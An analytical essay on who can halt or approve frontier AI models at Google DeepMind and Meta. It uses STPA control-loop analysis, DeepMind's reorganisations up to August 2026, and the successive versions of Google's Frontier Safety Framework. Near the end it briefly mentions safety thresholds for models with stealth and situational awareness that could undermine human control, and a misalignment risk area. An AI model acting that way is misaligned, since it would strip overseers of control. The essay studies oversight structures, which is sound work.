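# Tracing who can halt AI development at Google DeepMind and Meta

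## What a control chain is and how outsiders reconstruct one

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the main AI groups of two large technology companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. Both groups build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent is the holding company Alphabet. Meta Superintelligence Labs belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An embedded lab is an AI developer inside a company with a different main business. Microsoft and Amazon also have groups that build models. A standalone developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, has its own board and builds models as its main business.

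A control chain is the line of people and bodies through which orders to build, release or stop a model pass down and reports pass back up. If researchers at one of these labs found that a model was dangerous, someone would have to order a stop, and someone else might have the power to reverse it. Employees know parts of the chain, but outsiders have to piece it together from company announcements, court and securities filings, journalism, and safety frameworks, which are the rules companies publish for handling severe risks from their most capable models.

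The top of each chain is fairly easy to find. In August 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who had run Google DeepMind, told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the lab and report to Pichai (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Google's Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis became the lab's chair and an adviser. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg picked Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026), and Wang is now the company's chief AI officer. Outsiders have a much harder time establishing what happens below and between these people when a model looks unsafe.

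### The control loop

Safety engineers can draw chains of this kind using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out the theory behind it. Older methods look for the part that broke, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part worked as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (2018) by Leveson and Thomas includes the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated false signals from the unfolding of the landing legs as touchdown and cut the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

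The basic unit of a control chain is a loop in which a controller, which may be a person, a team or a computer program, sends control actions to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions based on a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Suppose an executive approves an AI lab's releases. She is the controller, preparing and launching an AI model is the controlled process, "stop this release" is one of her control actions, and test results and incident reports are her feedback. Her process model is what she believes about the AI model's abilities and safeguards. If a worrying test result doesn't get beyond the team that ran the test, she may approve the launch in good faith because her process model is out of date.

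Control loops form a hierarchy. The same executive is part of a process that her own chief executive controls, so a diagram of the whole company has authority running down the page and feedback running up. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing this diagram can expose faults before any further analysis. It may show that someone gives orders without the feedback needed to choose them well, that feedback reaches people who can do nothing about it, or that two controllers can send conflicting orders with no way to resolve them. Each of these faults is easy to imagine in a company with a research lab and a product division.

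The next step in STPA is to identify how each control action could lead to harm. The handbook lists four ways, which the order "stop this release" can illustrate. First, nobody may give the order, even though tests have found a dangerous capability and the safeguards are not ready. Second, somebody may give it when stopping is itself the hazard, because the release would have replaced a faulty model that people are already using. Third, the order may come at the wrong time. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, an order to stop cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Fourth, the order may last for the wrong length of time, as when a manager lifts a hold before engineers have tested the repair. Because the effect of an order depends on the circumstances, STPA requires the analyst to record the context every time.

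### Halting, launching and advising

Launch authority is the power to approve or refuse a model's release to users. Halt authority is the power to stop its training, further development or internal use. A person may hold one without the other. For example, an executive who can block a model's release may have no say over whether engineers keep training it or colleagues use it to write the company's code.

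Published safety rules often separate the power to halt development from the power to restrict a model's release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists as a separate element commitments to halt development if capabilities of concern emerge before the company can put mitigations in place. Under one company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company must restrict a model's release if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection for deployment, and must pause further development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. The evaluation gave this company 75% for its go/no-go rules, 90% for having a management-level risk committee, and 0% for naming an owner for each risk. A company can therefore publish a fairly clear rule about stopping without outsiders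 being able to tell who is responsible for applying it.

The difference between deciding and advising causes more confusion, partly because advisers can be very influential. STPA treats a pilot's emergency declaration as feedback to air traffic control, not a command, even though air traffic control has to respond. Similarly, a safety council (an internal committee that reviews models or research for risk) is a controller only if its refusal binds somebody. If executives must hear it but may then do as they like, it only provides feedback.

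Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, also hold that recommending a stop, asking for a delay and publishing concerns all fall short of control. They want every laboratory to name an individual, give a date and a number, and point to a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Until then, they treat the stop as a claim. Requiring an individual seems stricter than tracing a chain demands, since a committee whose vote binds the company does hold authority, however accountable it is. Their point about testing is harder to dismiss. Leveson and Thomas similarly warn that an arrow on a control structure diagram means only that an order can travel that way, and people may still ignore it.

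Outsiders can infer less than one might think from the fact that a company has never visibly stopped anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the number of stops is a poor measure, and that a better one is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. Such changes seldom leave a public trace.

### Reconstructing a chain from outside

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI governance, though mostly not to a named company's chain of command. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted the method to AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They left governance largely out of scope but expected the method to work there too. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes a developer's staff and teams in the control structure alongside its software. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025)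 also allows for humans in any part of the loop. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses the hierarchical diagram to map the institutions around algorithmic tools, starting from inventories of those tools called algorithm registers.

The closest precedent is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They combined published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws into a description of a generic frontier developer, then looked for the person or body behind each control action. The sources were fairly detailed on monitoring and access controls but much less so on controls higher up. Four control actions had no named holder, including the authority to pause or restrict a model's use. The sources named an officer who could expand internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci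 and colleagues treat these gaps as a finding about disclosure and do not conclude that nobody holds the powers, since a company may have an internal owner it has not disclosed.

To keep such silences visible, they labelled each element of the structure as stated explicitly, stated implicitly or absent, and in a second pass judged whether outside evidence supported what the texts implied. The links in a real company's control chain can be sorted into four similar grades. A link is *documented* if a company's own text or an official record states it, *reported* if journalists state it or someone alleges it in court, *inferred* if it follows from other facts, and *unknown* otherwise.

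An invented company, Tarn, shows how the grades combine. Tarn owns an AI lab and a product division. The conclusion to check is that a bad test result leads to a refusal that only the chief executive can reverse.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The safety council sends its test results to the head of the lab before each release | Tarn's published framework requires it | Documented |
| The head of the lab can refuse the release | A newspaper describes one refusal, citing two former employees | Reported |
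| Only the chief executive can reverse the refusal | The heads of the lab and of the product division both report to the chief executive, and nobody has described an appeal | Inferred |

The conclusion depends on all three links, so its grade can be no higher than "inferred", however official the first link looks. The narrower conclusion that the head of the lab can refuse a release depends only on the second link, so it keeps the grade "reported". If Tarn reorganised and nobody outside knew who reported to whom, the third link would become "unknown", and so would the full conclusion.

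A control chain deserves at most as much confidence as its weakest link, and it may deserve less. If three links are each 90% likely to be right, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%. The order of the grades is also partly a convention. A deduction from two official records can be more reliable than a newspaper story with a single anonymous source, so the evidence has to appear next to each grade for readers to judge.

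STPA normally relies on insiders to check the diagram. Leveson and Thomas have people who know the organisation review it, often in several rounds, because each reviewer may know only part of it. Nobody at Google or Meta does this for an outside analyst. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) identifies a subtler danger in the family of methods that includes STPA: an analysis is valid only within its frame, and the more detailed the frame, the easier it is to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. For example, a careful map of committees will not show a phone call between two executives.

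### Seven questions and a claim to test

The same seven questions can go to any AI developer, embedded or standalone.

1. Who may stop development?
2. Who may refuse a release?
3. Who appoints and can remove that person?
4. Does that person also answer for shipping the product?
5. Who settles a disagreement?
6. What reaches the board?
7. What must the company publish about the decision?

Questions 1 and 2 separate the authority to halt from the authority to launch. The next four come more from ordinary engineering practice than from anything specific to AI. Leveson and Thomas's sample requirements for applying STPA to a company's organisation include a technical authority that is independent of business strategy when schedule and quality conflict, a more senior person to resolve disputes between that authority and the project manager, and separate paths for raising technical risks. They credit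 such an authority in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, with more than 50 years without the accidents the programme covers, but add that independence tends to fade. Rosenbacke and colleagues test independence more bluntly by asking who can fire the supervisor.

Some jurisdictions set a legal minimum for question 7. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and have each laboratory publish a governance map showing who holds each power, who can override it, and which body must be told of the override. A company that published one would answer most of the seven questions in a page or two.

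Halt authority may be harder to trace at an embedded lab than at a standalone developer. This claim needs testing, but there are three possible causes.

The parent company's governance comes first. A lab embedded in a larger company answers to a chief executive and a board who also run other large businesses, and the founders of both Alphabet and Meta hold outsized voting power. Each extra level of governance adds a link that outsiders must establish, and it may also delay a halt. One failure pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe is procedural delay, in which the controller sees the need to act but the organisation's decision procedure takes too long for the order to help.

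Product pressure is the second proposed cause, and Meta is one example. The company expects capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. On a podcast that Witman reported on, Wang recalled that the finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside many times at an executive gathering to stress that the new model "has to work". If the person who can refuse a release also has to deliver the product, an outsider will struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. Standalone developers face product pressure too. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026.

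The third is sparse disclosure. A parent company reports on the whole group, so its reports can omit a decision about one model while covering search, advertising and data centres. This is probably the weakest of the three as it stands, because embedded labs are not the only ones that don't disclose who can pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues drew largely on documents from Anthropic and OpenAI and still found no one named as holding that power.

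Where the gaps fall should help distinguish these explanations. If the parent company is the cause, the unknown links should cluster where the lab meets the parent: appointments, appeals to the chief executive, and what information reaches the board. If standalone developers have unknown links in the same places, companies' ordinary reluctance to disclose information explains more of the gaps. The claim could also be backwards. A company whose chief executive clearly commands every division may have a shorter, clearer chain than a standalone developer that divides power among several bodies, even if the chief executive never uses that power to stop anything.

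## How DeepMind became a Google division that reports to the chief executive

DeepMind began as a standalone developer and became an embedded lab, so its history lets us compare the two arrangements within one organisation. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026). The buyer of a company can normally replace its directors, reassign its staff and use its technology as it likes. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to limit what Google could do, first with a contract and then by asking for a different legal structure.

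### The ethics board

DeepMind and Google signed the contract, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the purchase, according to an anonymous source in a magazine profile that 9to5Google summarised in *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. Under its reported terms, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI here means a system that can match people at practically any task. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

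If this account is right, the board could overrule Google only about AGI, and Google had the final say over DeepMind on everything else. The board's power would have started only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and 9to5Google doesn't mention a test for that or who would apply it. Control of a finished AGI also wouldn't have let the board halt the models that came before it, so a lab could train and release a dozen increasingly capable systems without triggering the clause.

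The agreement's existence is therefore graded "reported", because it rests on the word of one anonymous source. We don't know whether the agreement is still in force. Google became part of a new holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, and 9to5Google could only presume that the contract carried over. The question is more pressing now because Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that he felt AGI was close.

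### The failed talks on independence

The founders' next attempt would have changed who owned or governed the lab. The fullest account comes from Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Hassabis. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby found that Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards spinning DeepMind out of Google. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go.

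In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed. Alphabet had called them off in late April, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). DeepMind's managers had suggested several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

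In a partial spin-out, Google would probably have kept a stake but shared ownership with others, and its power to overrule the lab would have depended on the stake's size and terms. A nonprofit structure would have reduced Google's control further. In Britain, for example, many nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had become one, Google could have funded it under contract without being able to vote out its directors.

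Google refused both. Fudzilla presumed that Google wanted to keep control of the technology, which Pichai had described as key to the company's future. Google also had financial leverage because it was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted revenue from its research, according to a report at the time, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Hoffman's pledge would have made DeepMind less dependent on Google's money, but DeepMind would still have needed Google's consent because Google owned it.

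Singh reported that after the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this was the board from the 2014 agreement with new members or a different body, and whether its refusal would have been binding. Either way, it could have been a useful check on DeepMind but a weak one on Google, whose executives held most of the seats.

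The 2021 articles all draw on the same Wall Street Journal story, so their agreement adds little evidence. Mallaby's later book is a separate account, and it supports the central point that DeepMind's leaders wanted to leave and their owner refused.

### From research lab to product division

Two years later, on 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI research team. Google hoped the merger would "significantly accelerate" progress, Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google was afraid of falling behind. DeepMind had been a separate company inside Alphabet, and the merger made it a division of Google. Patel discussed this change with Hassabis in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*.

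Hassabis had led one of two competing research groups and now led both, including the work on Gemini, the company's main family of models. But he had less independence from the rest of Google. Pichai was his boss, as Sen (2026) notes in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, and could overrule him on anything.

Google then moved two more groups into the lab. In April 2024 Pichai announced that responsible-AI staff would move into Google DeepMind, among other changes meant to "simplify decisions", in a note that Google published as *Building for our AI future*. People who study a model's harms can do more when they work beside the people who train it, because they see problems earlier and can get access to unfinished versions. But they now have the same boss as the model builders, so if that boss dismisses a warning, they have no separate line of management to appeal to.

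The Gemini app followed in October 2024. Its team, led by Sissie Hsiao, had been part of Knowledge & Information, the group under Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business. Pichai moved the team to Google DeepMind under Hassabis, writing in Google's *The AI opportunity* that the change would improve feedback loops and allow fast deployment of new models in the app. Before the move, if the app team wanted to ship a model that the lab thought wasn't ready, Pichai was the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both. The move gave Hassabis that authority and made him responsible for the app as well as the research.

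In June 2025 Pichai created the title of chief AI architect and gave it to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, according to a memo seen by Reuters (2025). Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president of Google and reported to Pichai in the new role, while still reporting to Hassabis as chief technology officer. He was to move from London to California. His new task was to get models into Google's products faster. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* explains that model development had been outpacing the products built on it, and that Pichai wanted the products to evolve just as quickly.

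Suppose that Hassabis had wanted to hold back a Gemini model for another month of tests while Pichai wanted it in Search by a fixed date. Kavukcuoglu would have received one instruction from Hassabis as technology chief and the opposite one from Pichai as chief AI architect. Pichai's would have prevailed, because he outranked Hassabis. But Pichai no longer needed to overrule Hassabis openly, because he could give the order directly to the man running the technical work. Nobody has reported that this happened, but STPA's diagrams are good at showing arrangements that would allow it.

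By then or soon after, the formal chart may also have been wrong about who made day-to-day decisions on Gemini. Semafor later reported that Hassabis had stepped back from daily operations about a year before August 2026 and handed them to Kavukcuoglu. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* repeats this and adds that nobody forced Hassabis out and that he reportedly found management unfulfilling. Hassabis's August memo is consistent with the report, since he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

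### Who decided on military use

A dispute in spring 2026 gives some evidence of who had the final say over the lab's models. In April, Google signed a deal that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed an open letter to Pichai opposing the deal. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy. He had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as an ally.

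The letter's signatories evidently thought Pichai could reverse the decision. Hassabis's part in the decision is unknown. He may have supported the deal, opposed it and lost, or had no formal role, and each possibility would suggest a different chain of control.

Before the deal, in February 2025, Google had also removed from its public AI Principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Some London staff responded in May 2026 by seeking union recognition, partly to regain influence over such choices. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. A union could bargain over the terms of its members' work, and members might refuse some of it, but recognition alone would not give them authority over launches.

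### The change of command on 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google published the memos that put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the lab's daily operations, under Pichai. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind and remained chief AI architect, according to the part of Hassabis's letter that Gruber (2026) quotes. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

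Kavukcuoglu was now in charge of both the Gemini models and the app. Hassabis was to work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and to advise the lab's leaders, including Kavukcuoglu and Josh Woodward, who had run the Gemini app since April 2025. That wording comes from 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), which quotes both memos at length. Hassabis would also remain chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

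These links are all documented. Hassabis used to make the decisions, at least about daily operations, and now he advises. If he thinks a Gemini model is too dangerous to release, he can tell Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, but the published description of his new role doesn't give him the authority to stop the release.

In separate memos, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu both emphasised speed. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its work. Kavukcuoglu, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), described his main focus as the clearest possible path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, and wanted the lab to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He also wrote that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed. Memos about a reorganisation are partly written for investors and nervous staff, so they are poor evidence of how a leader would treat a bad test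 result, though better evidence of what he has to deliver. The news coverage of the memos did not mention the safety councils that review Google's models, or anyone's power to halt training.

Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive, and some staff took this as a sign that Google was absorbing the lab. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One said the company had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Engineers also feared that the "firewall" between the lab and its parent was breaking down, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy.

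Both articles appeared in Fortune within a few days of each other and may well rely on the same few engineers. Google's denial is also narrower than it sounds, because a lab can be free to choose its research topics and still have no power to refuse a release that the chief executive wants. Judging by the previous three years, there had been no firewall for some time before August. Pichai had already moved a product team into the lab and had the lab's technology chief also report to him.

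Dean left Google on the same day after 27 years. He was starting Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Dean told the New York Times that it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Nolan (2026), who also reported the remark in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, took him to mean that working outside a public company gave the team this freedom.

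Dean's remark is suggestive because he had been Google's chief scientist, but Axios presents it as a point about freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, and he did not describe Google overriding a safety concern. Google also still has some influence over him, because it is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing.

No later reorganisation has become public. The News International was still describing Kavukcuoglu as Google DeepMind's chief in late November 2026.

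### The late Gemini 3.5 Pro

The change of command came while the lab was late in releasing an important model. Google had unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its I/O conference in May and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all. It released three smaller models in the meantime. At the start of August, the company said 3.5 Pro was in testing.

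From outside, a late model can look just like one that somebody has refused to release, since either could fairly be described as "in testing." The available explanations for this delay are commercial and technical. Three engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, and one said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Some company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the problem. No one has reported a safety hold, so the delay should not count as one, though tests could still have played some part.

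It is also uncertain whether the delay caused the change of command. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) points out that Google did not attribute the change to delays. One of Nolan's engineers thought the lab's troubles might have sped up shifts in power already under way. If Hassabis had really handed over daily operations a year earlier, Kavukcuoglu was running the lab during the delay, so it would have been odd to replace Hassabis as punishment for it.

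The lab also lost two senior researchers in a single week in June, which added to the pressure. Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Alphabet had recently had negative cash flow for the first time because of its infrastructure spending, and that Kavukcuoglu was already leading the development of Gemini 4, the generation that includes Gemini 4 Argon. Another flagship model was overdue when he took over the lab. Together, these pressures would give anyone in his position strong reason to avoid a voluntary delay, whatever their views on safety.

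An executive who controls the supply of chips can slow or end a training run without ordering a halt, and the lab's own leaders cannot prevent this. According to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder, researchers were frustrated by their limited access to Google's own AI chips while its cloud business sold the chips to rivals such as Anthropic. Someone with authority over both the lab and the cloud business has to decide how many chips each gets. That person is most likely Pichai, though this is an inference. An engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to an underperforming unit by reorganising it and reallocating its computing power.

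### What a chair and a subsidiary's directors can decide

Hassabis's powers as chair of Google DeepMind are whatever Google and Alphabet choose to give him. The chair of a company leads its board of directors, but Google DeepMind is a division, and a division is not a legal person. It cannot own property or sign contracts in its own right, and the law does not require it to have a board. Hassabis's powers as chief executive also came from Google and Alphabet, so in August he lost management responsibilities rather than a legal right to refuse.

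A UK-registered company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is behind part of the lab. Its directors have duties under British law, and it files annual accounts, most recently the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The August announcement concerned the division and did not make Hassabis chair of this company's board. Even that post would bring modest powers. Under the standard articles that many British private companies use, the chair runs directors' meetings and has a casting vote if the vote is tied.

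The directors as a group have more authority. They can ordinarily decide what their company signs, buys, sells or licenses. How much control this gives them over building a model depends on the company's resources, and it has no staff of its own. Other companies in the Alphabet group employ the workforce directly, according to DeepMind's statement for 2024 on how its directors carry out their duties. The directors delegate operational decisions to management. Managers inform Alphabet's board about research collaborations, business relationships and compliance, and the directors then receive that information too.

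A subsidiary's managers usually report to its directors, who report to the parent. Here the stated recipient of feedback is the parent's board, and the subsidiary's directors receive the same information as that board. DeepMind's statement for 2023 uses the same wording, although DeepMind merged with Google Brain that year. The repetition suggests that lawyers reuse a stock paragraph each year, so it may only loosely describe how information actually flows.

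If the directors concluded that a Gemini model was too dangerous to train further, they could probably refuse to let their own company contribute to it. But they do not employ the engineers, and no public record shows that they control the data centres or the model's weights. If another Google company owns the weights and the computers, it could continue the training. Alphabet could also replace the directors, since British law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote. The directors must use independent judgment, but their main duty is to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, which in a subsidiary means the parent.

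A director could still object, have the objection recorded or resign, and any of these might embarrass Google. This gives directors influence, but not the authority to halt development. That conclusion is an inference, and it would change if DeepMind Technologies turned out to own something essential to Gemini, or if the 2014 agreement on intellectual property turned out to still bind Google.

### The case for a shorter line

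The reorganisation can also be read as an improvement. Nolan writes that it seems to remove a layer between the lab and its parent. Kavukcuoglu used to answer to Hassabis for the models and to Pichai for their use in products. Now he answers to Pichai for both. If Google releases a dangerous model, one executive will have run its development and one chief executive will have overseen him, so neither can say that the decision belonged to someone else. A worrying result also passes through one fewer person before it reaches Pichai, and an order from him to stop would reach the engineers sooner.

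This argument has some merit, especially given that for a year Hassabis had the title while Kavukcuoglu reportedly did the work. It is also not obvious that Hassabis was the more cautious of the two. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that his desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission. Losing him as chief executive removes someone who might have said no, although he had not done so.

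The argument's weak point is what Pichai gets to hear. The table traces the reporting lines of the people who build Gemini and the people who run the Gemini app, who could disagree over a launch, up to the first person in charge of both groups.

| Period | Lab that builds Gemini | Gemini app | First person in charge of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | Hassabis | Raghavan's group | Pichai |
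| October 2024 to August 2026 | Hassabis, with Kavukcuoglu reportedly running operations in the last year | Hassabis | Hassabis |
| Since August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |

When the lab and the app had different bosses, any serious disagreement they couldn't settle themselves had to go to Pichai. Since October 2024, one executive below him has been able to settle it. That executive reports directly to Pichai, but Pichai may see only the decision and never learn that anyone objected. Outsiders are even less likely to find out, because two executives who disagree are more likely to leave evidence of it than one executive weighing his own priorities. The August change made it clearer who is responsible for Gemini, but it did little to show how that person would decide against releasing it.

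Hassabis could partly make up for this. He has a direct relationship with Pichai and no longer has to deliver Gemini on time, so he has some of the independence from schedule pressure that Leveson and Thomas want in a technical authority. But his advice would not be worth much unless he keeps seeing the lab's test results, and it is unknown whether he does. Pichai could also ignore his advice.

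## Who approves a model under Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, so its head does not have to judge the dangers of a new Gemini model alone. The company has published four versions of the framework since May 2024. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was the latest on its list in July.

The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), capabilities at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. A model reaches one CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches another if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google can release such a model only after its staff write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that safeguards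 have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Whoever accepts or rejects the safety case has launch authority over Google's riskiest models.

### From named councils to a "governance function"

When Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0, it called the framework exploratory and did not name anyone who would approve decisions under it. The company did promise that if a model reached the thresholds in a set of early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or would adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. The second option weakened the promise, because the company could sometimes keep it by running more precise tests while continuing development or deployment.

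Under version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), a model now triggered a review when it reached an alert threshold, a warning point set somewhat before a CCL. Staff then had to write a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve. The framework now named examples of these bodies, which were the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. If available safeguards might not be enough, the plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development until better ones were ready.

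This is the closest Google has come in public to naming who could halt development, but the list of councils begins with "such as", so a body that isn't on it could also approve a plan. There is also no rule for when one council approves a plan and another refuses it, which is one of the faults a control structure diagram should expose.

The named councils were responsible for response plans, which arise while a model is still in development. General release was a separate decision, allowed only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the model's safety case adequate. The company did not say which body that was. Google DeepMind (2025) confirmed in its post announcing version 2.0 that general release required the body's approval.

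In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the council names and the wording about a hold. It kept the response plans but no longer specified who approves them. For releases, it replaced the "corporate governance body" with "the appropriate governance function". A body is normally a group with members and perhaps minutes, while a function could be a committee, a department or a single manager. These changes came almost eleven months before Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, so the change of leadership cannot explain them.

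Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) again has a governance section, but it is one paragraph long. Google describes its internal structure as well established and comprehensive, with clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The new version also has a three-page glossary, which defines even ordinary terms such as "internal deployments" but not "appropriate governance function".

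| Version | Who approves | What needs approval | Putting development on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Nobody named | No approval step | The company "would" do so, or add protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Bodies "such as" three named councils for response plans; an unnamed body for safety cases | Response plans; general release | A response plan "may involve" it |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "The appropriate governance function" | All external release; large-scale internal use of some models | Not mentioned |
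| 3.1, April 2026 | "The appropriate governance function", plus a paragraph on governance | All external release; high-risk internal use of some models | Not mentioned |

In version 3.0 of the framework, Google extended approval from general release to all external release and some uses inside the company. It also removed everything it had written about a hold on development.

Smaller edits also went in both directions. In version 3.1, Google deleted the words "for example", which had introduced its conditions for accepting a risk in version 3.0. This makes the conditions firmer. But it also deleted "reliably" from its statement that the process prevents unacceptably risky models from reaching users.

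Google also stopped calling itself "Google DeepMind" in the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 article in the Frontier Risk newsletter, treats this as new in version 3.1, though version 3.0 already refers only to Google. The change is smaller than it may seem, since version 2.0 already covered "Google models" and listed a council from the parent company. Still, readers can no longer assume that the approver works at Google DeepMind.

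### The five steps of version 3.1

Suppose Google has trained a new Gemini model that turns out to be unusually good at biology. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the model goes through five steps.

Most of the first step, risk identification, happens before the model exists. Google has picked four areas where it thinks severe harm is most likely: CBRN threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area covering misalignment and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning models that speed up AI research. For each area, staff write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

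In the second step, inherent risk assessment, evaluators find out what the model could do without safeguards. They must do this before the first external release of a new frontier model. They run early warning evaluations built around the scenarios, and try to give the model tools and extra computing power to avoid underestimating it. A later version of the same model needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities and Google believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

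Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when Google cannot rule out that, without added safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

The third step is risk mitigation. If the biology model has reached an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan. Most plans will consist of security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft or tampering, and deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. If the model is still far from the CCL and staff consider its risks acceptable, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. That may be sensible when a test proves too easy,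 but it also lets staff respond to a model reaching the threshold by changing the threshold, and Google doesn't name anyone who must approve the change.

The fourth step is residual risk assessment, which covers the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Testers might find, for example, that determined users can still get parts of a dangerous protocol from the model. If the model has reached a CCL, staff add a safety case.

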